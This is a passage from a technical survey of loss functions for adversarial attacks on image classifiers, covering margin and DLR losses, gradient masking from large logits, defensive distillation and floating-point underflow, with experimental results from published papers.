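Using the whole budget on δ₂ lowers the true class's logit, so both rival classes gain on it equally. Using part of it on δ₁ raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's, and the lowered logit reduces the increase in cross-entropy that the raised one produces. This result is not due to a flaw in the search, because 0.97 is the exact maximum.

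The failure depends on the budget. In this example, an error exists once the budget exceeds 0.71, but the cross-entropy maximiser is correctly classified until the budget reaches 1. Between those values, the attacker wrongly reports that the input is robust. Below 0.71 there is no error to find, and above 1 both objectives find one.

### Maximising the margin loss instead

Robey and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the attacker chooses a rival class j and a permitted perturbation δ together to maximize M_j(δ), the logit of j minus the logit of the true class at x + δ. If the maximum is positive, the chosen perturbation causes an error. Apart from ties, an error requires some M_j to be positive, so if the maximum is zero or negative, no permitted perturbation causes an error.

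This holds for any classifier, linear or not. Croce and Hein had already observed that the margin loss has a positive global maximum whenever an adversarial example exists. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) had proved a narrower but more practical result, that gradient steps targeting one rival class at a time always reach the best perturbation when the classifier is linear and the permitted set is convex. Robey and colleagues present their proposition as extending this theorem to non-linear networks. However, it only establishes that an attack should look for the highest margin loss. A neural network's margin loss still has local maxima, and the proposition does not guarantee that a search will avoid getting stuck at them.

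Their attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), follows the proposition closely. It runs as follows:

1. Start one perturbation for each of the K − 1 rival classes.
2. For each rival j, take a gradient step that raises M_j, then return the perturbation to the permitted set.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Keep the perturbation with the highest M_j.

Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps and a single start on nine leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, at 8/255. Robust accuracy was between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack. On the most robust model, it was 70.78% under BETA and 70.69% under AutoAttack. The largest gap, 0.17 points, is 17 of the 10,000 test images. AutoAttack took about five times as long as BETA.

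These results support attacking one rival at a time more than they support BETA in particular. A targeted version of Auto-PGD, which also takes the rivals separately and maximises a rescaled margin loss, matched BETA on one of the nine models and found slightly more errors on the other eight, with the same number of steps. The comparison also does not show how many errors a cross-entropy attack would have missed on these models. On a smaller network that they had trained adversarially with PGD, ten steps of BETA gave a robust accuracy of 43.64% and forty steps of PGD gave 45.91%. But ten steps for each of nine rivals is 90 gradient steps, so BETA had more computation as well as a different objective. (They also train networks on BETA's perturbations, in place of those that PGD finds.)

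### How often it happens in trained networks

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one image was perturbed in two ways, each within a budget of 8/255, and classified by a trained CIFAR-10 network. After the first perturbation, the network assigned a probability of 30.25% to the true class and 20.24% to its strongest rival, so its prediction was correct, with a loss of 1.196. After the second, it assigned 34.74% to the true class and 57.45% to a rival, so its prediction was wrong, although the loss was lower, at 1.057. The paper calls images like the first "non-adversarial examples with high loss values".

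The example shows that perturbing the same image can produce outputs like A and B. It does not show that a perfect cross-entropy attacker would have failed on that image, because neither perturbation necessarily maximizes the loss. Any perturbation that pushed the loss above 2.30 would cause a wrong prediction.

Counting the true failures would require the exact maximum of cross-entropy for every test image, which generally can't be computed for large networks. Researchers can compare attacks instead. Le and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and the full AutoAttack on one network for each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 58.39% under the cross-entropy attack and 55.54% under AutoAttack. The corresponding figures were 33.55% and 27.68% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 29.34% and 25.26% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and was tested with half the budget.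 The cross-entropy attack therefore missed errors on roughly 3% to 6% of images, but some of this gap may come from AutoAttack's different search methods rather than its different objectives.

In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) separate the two causes better by keeping the search method the same. They ran 20-step PGD with three objectives and measured the attack success rate in per cent. SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

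| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.27 | 73.60 | 41.89 | 78.78 |
| Margin loss | 49.13 | 74.55 | 45.08 | 81.19 |
| Margin loss, one run per rival | 51.36 | 76.52 | 47.56 | 82.97 |

The last two rows have the same exact maximum, since the highest margin loss is the highest M_j over all the rivals. The difference between them, 2.23 points on CIFAR-10, must therefore come from the search, which also benefits from the extra runs. Only the difference between the first two rows, 0.86 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.19 on SVHN, can reflect the choice of objective. It is an imperfect measure of how often the objectives disagree, because part of it may come from one loss being easier to maximize than the other, and a margin attack that gets stuck will miss some of the errors it could have found with its better objective.

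Gowal and colleagues use linear classifiers with one input coordinate and three classes to show how an attack on the margin loss can miss an existing error. The margin loss compares the true class only with the highest-scoring incorrect class. If the search starts on the wrong side of the input, it moves towards a class that cannot overtake the true class within the perturbation budget, and never moves back towards the one that can. They drew a million random classifiers and ran PGD on the margin loss from two random starts. It succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that could be misclassified within the budget, and on 92.39% of those where only one incorrect class could overtake the true class. Running the attack once for each incorrect class, with that class as the target, succeeded every time.

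The proposition implies that the exact maximum of the margin loss produces an error whenever one is possible, so if a margin attack does worse than a cross-entropy attack, its search has failed to find that maximum. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports several models on which this happened, although the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average. Gowal and colleagues found the two losses about equally good on most models.

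Multiplying the logits by 10 before computing cross-entropy provides further evidence that the search often matters more than the objective. The predictions stay the same, but on a ten-class problem, the most by which the cross-entropy maximiser can fall short of the maximum margin loss drops from 2.2 to 0.22. If the objective were the main obstacle, this should make the attack stronger on most networks. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. For the defence named in the title, which gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, robust accuracy fell from 53.76% under ordinary PGD to 43.89% with the multiplied logits. For standard adversarial training, it rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. They attribute both changes to the strength of the gradients. In the second case,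 an objective closer to the margin loss produced a weaker attack, which is hard to explain except by a worse search.

Attackers can also find some errors they would otherwise miss by checking the prediction at every step. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) uses the term "silent success" for an attack that passes through a misclassified point but returns a correctly classified one. Gowal and colleagues describe a version of PGD that avoids this by keeping any misclassified point it reaches, whichever loss it maximizes. In the three-class example, the check would not help an attack that starts from the original input, because following the gradient from that input leads straight to the cross-entropy maximum without passing through any misclassified points.

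Other losses can have the same fault. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss inconsistent if an attack may fail even when its optimiser always finds the maximum. They list consistency of the loss among the lessons from five of the thirteen published defences they broke. They chose this small sample to illustrate different defensive ideas, so five in thirteen does not estimate how often plain cross-entropy fails.

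### Similar average losses, different robust accuracy

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* reports what looks like a much larger disagreement between loss and error. The study adversarially trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, once with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 0.1, the two models had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, the model trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, while the model trained at 0.2 had 68.24%. The study concludes that average loss does not reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones.

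The change in budget explains almost all of this contrast. At 0.1, where the study measured the losses, the robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so the models were similar in both average loss and robust accuracy. Their robust accuracies differ much more at 0.2, a budget that was not used to train the first model. Robust accuracy at 0.1 would have predicted robust accuracy at 0.2 just as poorly as the average loss did. Testing whether loss and error disagree would also require the average losses at 0.2.

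The study's preferred measure is the number of steps before an image is first misclassified, which separated the two models more clearly at 0.1. This number depends on the predictions, so it measures errors more directly than average loss does.

Two models could have similar average losses and very different error rates at the same budget. Every error adds at least log 2 to the total loss, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by log 2. An average loss of 0.440 is consistent with any error rate from zero to 63%.

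## Confident predictions, logit scale and vanishing gradients

An attack can also miss an existing error because the computer rounds the gradient to zero. With cross-entropy, this happens on inputs that the classifier gets right with very high confidence. The gradient's loss factor, p − e_y, shows why. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient can be written as

g = sum over rivals k of p_k ∇(z_k − z_y)

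The loss gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes. Each term is the gradient of that class's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit, and its weight is the class's predicted probability. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the loss gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

In exact arithmetic, a small gradient would not stop an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very small gradient can round to zero, and whether it does depends on the size of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant keeps their order, so the predictions and decision boundaries stay the same. But it also multiplies the gaps between the logits, and the probabilities depend on the exponentials of those gaps.

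### The arithmetic in single precision

Attacks typically run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. The table multiplies the cat picture's logits (3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog) by increasing constants. The last column gives the loss factor as stored in single precision.

| Multiplier | Gap between cat and dog | Exact probability of dog | Stored probability of cat | Stored loss factor (cat, dog, frog) |
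|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.844 | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) |
| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| 50 | 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 | (0, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, 0) |
| 100 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |

The gradient disappears in two stages. At a gap of 20, the softmax adds 1 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The nearest single-precision numbers to 1 are about 10⁻⁷ away, so the sum rounds to 1, and so does the probability of cat. The cat entry of the loss factor should be −2.1 × 10⁻⁹ but becomes exactly 0. The dog entry stays nonzero because single precision can store very small numbers when they aren't added to much larger ones. The attack therefore still has a direction, but the wrong one, because it raises the dog logit and ignores the cat logit.

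The stored loss is also exactly 0 and stays there until the gap falls below about 17. This is a problem for attacks that judge their progress by comparing loss values, such as Auto-PGD. It would find no improvement, halve its step size and return to an earlier point, even if the gap had been closing.

The second stage comes near a gap of 100. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the dog entry underflows (rounds to zero) at a gap of about 103. Some hardware rounds numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ to zero, which lowers the limit to 87. Once all the entries are zero, PGD has no direction to move in and returns its starting point.

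*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the corresponding limits as 16.64 for half precision (16 bits) and 744.44 for double precision (64 bits). Higher precision raises the limit but doesn't remove the problem, since a defender can always multiply the logits by a larger constant. Ordinary training also favors larger logits, because scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy on every input that the classifier already gets right.

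### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of vanishing gradients involved a defence whose designers took small gradients as a sign of robustness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, which uses a softmax with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

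A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

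Papernot and colleagues showed that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the network's weights to retain this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this needed further formal analysis.

Their tests seemed to support this. They used an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and tried 900 times on each network to make it predict a chosen wrong class. At T = 100, distillation reduced the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. The average size of the distilled network's gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that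 the defence also stopped FGSM.

The argument about sensitivity fails because training does not keep the logits fixed. A network trained at T = 100 can produce the probabilities it needs by making its logits about 100 times larger. When the temperature goes back to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided by 100. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. In most cases, the probabilities of the wrong classes and the gradient both rounded to zero in single precision.

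Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already broken the defence in July 2016. They adapted the same kind of few-pixel attack, mainly by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradient. The adapted attack produced the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the difference in success rates doesn't show that distillation makes networks weaker.

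In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits, and their attacks succeeded on every distilled image for all three norms tested. Distillation made the attacks somewhat harder, raising the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They say that this adds almost no value, which seems fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10. Their evidence on temperature is clearer. As they raised T from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the older attack failed more often, but the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found was only −0.05.

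Vanishing gradients do not explain every failed attack on distilled networks. One version of the few-pixel attack takes its gradients from the logits, so they never vanish, but it still failed. This attack weights all logits equally, so it can reject a useful pixel because changing that pixel also raises the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make this problem worse. Dividing the logits by T should have restored the gradient for FGSM, but distilled networks still resisted the attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

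In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, the defence's designers, acknowledged that attackers could now evade it and proposed a variant.

### Dividing the logits of a CIFAR-10 model

Croce and Hein showed that logit scale alone can determine the result of an evaluation. They took a defended CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, named "neural level sets" after its training method, and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The four versions make identical predictions on every input, so their true robust accuracy is the same. For each version, they ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images, using cross-entropy and ε = 0.031, and counted the zeros in the gradient.

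With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu and Xu later found that most of this model's gaps between the two largest logits were above the single-precision limit, with some around 25,000. For an input with a gap of 5,000, dividing by 10 leaves a gap of 500, which is still far too large. Dividing by 100 leaves 50, so part of the gradient remains, and dividing by 1,000 leaves 5, which avoids the problem. Double precision would not help with a gap of 5,000, since its limit is about 744.

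In the full evaluation of the same model, PGD on cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by more than 38 percentage points. The model's accuracy on unchanged images is 81.30%. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD on cross-entropy, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, and all six gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. The settings made no difference because there was hardly any gradient to follow. With the margin loss, the best of the six versions gave 40.21%, and AutoAttack gave 40.22%.

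The gradient of the margin loss does not vanish in this way, because the loss contains no exponentials. The gradient's size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could therefore, in principle, mask it too. They designed the DLR loss, which is unaffected by scale, to avoid this.

### Rescaling by the gap between the top two logits

A single constant may suit some inputs and not others, because the gaps vary. Yu and Xu therefore rescale the logits separately for each input and at each step. Their loss is called MIFPE, for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors":

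MIFPE(z, y) = CE(T z / Δ, y)

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and T is a constant set to about 1. The attack treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so the gradient leaves out any change in the loss that comes from changing Δ. With T = 1, the top two rescaled logits always differ by 1. The cat picture's logits become (1.5, 0.5, 0) whether they started as (3, 1, 0) or (300, 100, 0), and the loss factor is (−0.37, 0.23, 0.14) in both cases.

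On the neural level sets model, robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 40.06% with MIFPE and 40.07% with the margin loss. Either MIFPE or the margin loss therefore solves the underflow problem.

Yu and Xu also claim that rounding errors weaken attacks even when the gradient does not underflow. They tested a model whose logit gaps stay below about 10, trained with TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. They held the rescaled gap at a chosen value T throughout the attack. The attack was strongest near T = 1, where they also found the smallest relative rounding error in the gradient. With the usual logits, robust accuracy was 55.21% under cross-entropy, 53.94% under the margin loss and 53.22% under MIFPE.

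In Yu and Xu's own test, ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy at half, single and double precision. They conclude that higher precision is not a remedy, but the result also suggests that rounding was not the main problem on this model. Double precision makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than single precision does, so it should have removed most of the damage they cause.

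With more than two classes, rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the rival classes, which is another possible explanation for the improvement. At logits of (2, 1.9, 0), where the dog class is just below the top class, cross-entropy gives the frog class 13% of the rivals' total weight. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap of 0.1, which turns them into (20, 19, 0), and the frog's share falls to almost nothing. Close to the decision boundary, MIFPE therefore points in nearly the same direction as the margin loss. Further away, at (3, 1, 0), it gives the frog 38% of the weight, compared with 27% under cross-entropy. This fits what Yu and Xu saw on samples where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the margin fell quickly to near zero and then stayed positive, while under MIFPE it kept falling. An experiment that changed only the weights, or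 only the rounding error, could distinguish the two explanations.

### The 2025 analysis of the scale factor

Yu and Xu chose T = 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best value. They assume that rounding can add an error of up to a fixed size to the gradient, for example 2⁻²³ in single precision. The relative error is then smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. If c = T/Δ is the number that multiplies the logits, the size of that part before an untargeted attack succeeds is proportional to

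c (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the true class's probability after rescaling. If c is very small, the product is small because of its first factor. If c is large, 1 − p_y shrinks exponentially. The best value lies in between, and it depends on the logits, so the attack recomputes it at every step.

The analysis covers four phases, but they need only two rules:

- **Untargeted before success, and targeted after success.** The class named in the loss has the highest logit, and the best scale is at the peak of the product above.
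- **Untargeted after success, and targeted before success.** Another class has the highest logit. The useful part of the gradient keeps growing with c, so the best scale is the largest one at which the probability of the class named in the loss does not underflow. If z_1 and z_2 are the two largest logits and z_c is the logit of that class, this gives T = 103.28 × (z_1 − z_2) / (z_1 − z_c) in single precision, with a minimum of 1.

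Yu and colleagues' formula for the peak expresses the best T in terms of sums of exponentials that also depend on T, so the equation still has to be solved for T. Their proof treats these sums as constants.

With two classes, solving the equation gives T = 1.28, but the product is already at 97% of its maximum at T = 1, so the new loss, T-MIFPE, can improve only slightly on the old one in this case. The experimental results are consistent with this. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the CIFAR-10 models after 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The last column shows the RobustBench value, which comes from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

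| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering limits (large) | 67.96 | 66.70 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 40.15 | 40.12 | 39.77 |

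On CIFAR-10, T-MIFPE beat MIFPE by at most 0.19 percentage points, or 19 of the 10,000 test images, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet models. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small may be due to chance. They also tested only untargeted attacks. If an attack keeps the errors it finds, better gradients after success don't improve its result, so only one of the four phases could affect these results.

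Both losses do better when judged by the compute they use. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget, T-MIFPE came within 0.36 points of the RobustBench value with about a fiftieth of the steps. On the other model, trained with MMA, a method that enlarges the distance to the decision boundary, T-MIFPE missed errors on more than 7% of the images. On MNIST, it fell short by more than 3 points on two of five models. Neither loss can replace AutoAttack, though they could improve it. When Yu and Xu added MIFPE to AutoAttack, the measured robust accuracy of one model fell from 40.22% to 39.89%.

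### Which inputs an attack wrongly reports as robust

Underflow depends on the input, so within one model an attack on cross-entropy can work normally on an input with a logit gap of 10 and fail to move one with a gap of 200. The evaluation then counts the second input as robust because the classifier was confident about it, whether or not an adversarial example lies nearby.

On the neural level sets model, 78.94% of the test images survived PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% survived AutoAttack. At least 49% of the images that survived PGD therefore had adversarial examples within the budget. Anyone who used PGD to study which images are robust would have selected images largely by the model's confidence.

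Confident predictions can also be robust, which makes it harder to notice when a vanished gradient is mistaken for robustness. In a linear classifier, inputs with larger margins are further from the decision boundary. But multiplying the classifier's score by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger without changing any distance. A large margin is therefore informative only in comparison with other inputs to the same model, and when an attack fails because its gradient has vanished, the failure doesn't show whether the boundary is distant or the scale is large.

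### Gradient masking and how to check for it

Gradient masking is the general name for this kind of failure: the model's gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples, although the examples exist. Large logits are one cause. Another is a model whose output jumps as the input changes, so that the gradient at a point says little about nearby points. Researchers usually check for masking in several ways:

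- **Inspect the gradient.** Count its zero entries and look at the logit gaps. This detects underflow but not a gradient that is non-zero and misleading.
- **Change the scale or the loss.** Divide the logits by a constant, or run the same search on the margin loss. If robust accuracy falls sharply, the first result was wrong.
- **Attack without gradients.** Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores. It should normally do worse than an attack that can also use gradients. On the neural level sets model it gave 47.99%, far below the 78.94% from PGD with cross-entropy. On a model with a discontinuous output, Croce and Hein found a robust accuracy of 39.99% with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 20.44% with Square Attack. A longer run of Square Attack on 500 images brought it down to 8.0%.
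- **Transfer examples from another model.** Carlini and Wagner attacked an undefended MNIST network until it was confidently wrong, then gave the same images to a distilled network. Once they required a large enough margin of error on the first network, nearly all the images also fooled the second. The attack needed no gradients from the distilled network.
- **Raise the budget.** At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that image only one label, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If an attack reports more than that, it is missing errors.

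## Alternative attack losses and how they compare

Changing the loss can fix an attack that fails because its gradient has vanished, but the choice of loss also matters on models without this problem. Most replacements for cross-entropy compare the true class with one other class. They differ mainly in how they treat the remaining classes and the scale of the logits.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

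In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for a targeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation δ. The attack minimises c × f plus the size of δ, where the constant c weights f, and f falls to zero or below once the classifier predicts the target class t. The table gives their results on MNIST for randomly chosen targets, with one of their three methods for keeping pixel values valid. "Largest other" means the largest value among the classes other than t, and softplus(a) = log(1 + exp(a)) is a smooth version of max(0, a).

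| Objective | Formula for f | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy, with a constant added | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | max(0, largest other probability − p_t) | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | softplus(largest other probability − p_t) − log 2 | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | max(0, 0.5 − p_t) | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | −log(2p_t) | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | max(0, largest other logit − z_t) | 100% | 3.47 |
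| f7 | softplus(largest other logit − z_t) − log 2 | 100% | 3.53 |

The printed formula for f5 takes the logarithm of a negative number, so the table shows what was probably the intended version. The lengths are averages over successful attacks only, which makes f2, f3 and f4 look better than they should, since they probably failed on the harder cases.

The gradients with respect to the logits explain most of the pattern. For f6, the gradient is +1 for the largest other class and −1 for the target until the target leads, and then zero. For f7, these two entries shrink smoothly as the target pulls ahead. The gradient of f5 is p − e_t, which is large when the target's probability is near zero. The gradients of f2, f3 and f4 contain the probabilities as factors, so they are close to zero when the network is confident in the original class, as it is at the start of the attack.

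Carlini and Wagner called cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives. It needed the longest perturbations among those that always succeeded, but three others failed on about half the cases. They explain its performance by the gradient of f1, which averages 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, so the search lowers f greedily and does little to keep δ small. This explanation doesn't fit cross-entropy for the target class, whose gradient starts out large. It fits cross-entropy for the true class better, but the paper's notation doesn't make clear which one f1 uses. If the corrected formula for f5 is right, f5 is cross-entropy for the target class apart from a constant, and it did almost as well as f6.

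The argument about c also doesn't apply to PGD with a fixed budget, which has no such constant. Carlini and Wagner chose f6 for their attacks and replaced the zero in it with −κ. The search then continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, so a larger κ produces more confident errors.

### Margin loss, DLR and probability margin

Let r be the rival class with the largest logit. The untargeted margin loss is z_r − z_y, and it equals the cross-entropy for the true class minus the cross-entropy for r:

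CE(x, y) − CE(x, r) = (−z_y + log S) − (−z_r + log S) = z_r − z_y

Here S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The log S term cancels, which removes both the influence of the other classes and the saturation that makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. For the cat picture with logits (3, 1, 0), the two cross-entropies are 0.17 and 2.17, so the margin loss is 0.17 − 2.17 = −2. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out this relationship in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, but write it as a sum because they define the second loss with the opposite sign.

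Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) so that the scale of the logits would cancel too:

DLR = (z_r − z_y) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

The denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. While the prediction is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0. If D is the denominator and z_c is the third-largest logit, the gradient on the logits is −(z_r − z_c)/D² for the true class, 1/D for the rival and −(z_y − z_r)/D² for the third class. DLR therefore increases when an attack raises the rival logit or lowers the third, as well as when it lowers the true-class logit. This means an attack can increase DLR without getting closer to a misclassification. If it lowers the frog logit from 0 to −1 and leaves the cat and dog logits at 3 and 1, DLR rises from −0.67 to −0.50, but the gap between cat and dog is still 2.

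The probability margin loss of Xie and colleagues makes the same comparison as the margin loss but uses probabilities, p_r − p_y. Its gradient on the logits is

p_y (p − e_y) − p_r (p − e_r)

The two brackets are the cross-entropy gradients for the true class and the rival. The margin loss gives both a weight of 1, while the probability margin weights them by p_y and p_r. When the classifier is confident in the true class, p_y is much larger than p_r, and the probability-margin attack roughly follows ordinary cross-entropy. Near the decision boundary the two weights are almost equal, and the attack concentrates on the top two classes. At logits of (3, 1, 0), the frog class gets 13% of the weight on the wrong classes, compared with 27% under cross-entropy. At (2, 1.9, 0), it gets less than 1%, compared with 13% under cross-entropy.

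The next table gives all four losses for the cat picture, and again with its logits multiplied by ten. The values assume exact arithmetic.

| Loss | Value at (3, 1, 0) | Gradient on the logits | Value at (30, 10, 0) | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (−2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Margin | −2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −20 | (−1, 1, 0) |
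| DLR | −0.67 | (−0.111, 0.333, −0.222) | −0.67 | (−0.011, 0.033, −0.022) |
| Probability margin | −0.73 | (−0.228, 0.198, 0.031) | −1.00 | (−4.1 × 10⁻⁹, 4.1 × 10⁻⁹, 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴) |

Multiplying a model's logits by ten leaves the DLR loss's gradient with respect to the input unchanged, because the gradient with respect to the logits becomes ten times smaller while each logit becomes ten times more sensitive to the input. The margin loss's input gradient becomes ten times larger, which makes no difference to an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. The probability margin saturates like cross-entropy, so its gradient can still vanish when the logits are large.

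DLR and the probability margin, like the margin loss, are positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so an input that exactly maximizes any of the three is misclassified whenever an error is possible. If maximizing one of these losses finds more errors than maximizing another in an experiment, the difference must come from the search for the maximum.

### Comparisons on defended models

Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Across all their versions of PGD, the margin loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

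A few unusual defences have a large effect on these averages. On one CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. That model accounts for roughly 2 points of the 5.5-point gap between the two averages. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, cross-entropy was the stronger loss, leaving a robust accuracy of 44.75% compared with 46.03% for DLR, even though the DLR attack had five restarts.

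A year later, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 iterations of Auto-PGD on 19 defended CIFAR-10 models. Among the same three losses, the margin loss was strongest on 12 models, cross-entropy on 4 and DLR on 3. They had also noticed that untargeted attacks mostly push images towards a few classes, such as cats towards dogs, and designed a loss called Jitter to spread the search:

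Jitter = ‖softmax(10 z / max|z_i|) + noise − e_y‖₂

The division fixes the scale of the logits, and the random noise changes the weight on each rival class from step to step. Once the attack has caused a misclassification, it divides the loss by the size of the perturbation to favor smaller perturbations.

Jitter found more errors than any of the three older losses on every model. The gain over the best of them was 13.8 points on a model by Jin and Rinard and at most 2.3 points on the others. That model's logits are so close to zero that its highest probability never reaches 0.51. On this model, rescaling the logits cut robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, replacing cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance cut it to 18.13%, and adding noise cut it to 7.54%. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the amount of noise for each model on 100 images, an advantage the other losses did not have.

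Like cross-entropy, the Euclidean distance can be higher for a correct prediction than for a wrong one. Applied directly to the two ten-class outputs discussed earlier, it gives 0.93 for output A, which is correct, and 0.78 for output B, which is wrong. Jitter still beat two losses without this fault on all 19 models, so its better search more than made up for it.

Xie and colleagues compared losses on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for the ImageNet models, and each untargeted attack ran for 100 steps. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The "mixed classifier" combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are large image networks.

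| Model | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | Alternating losses | MIFPE | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
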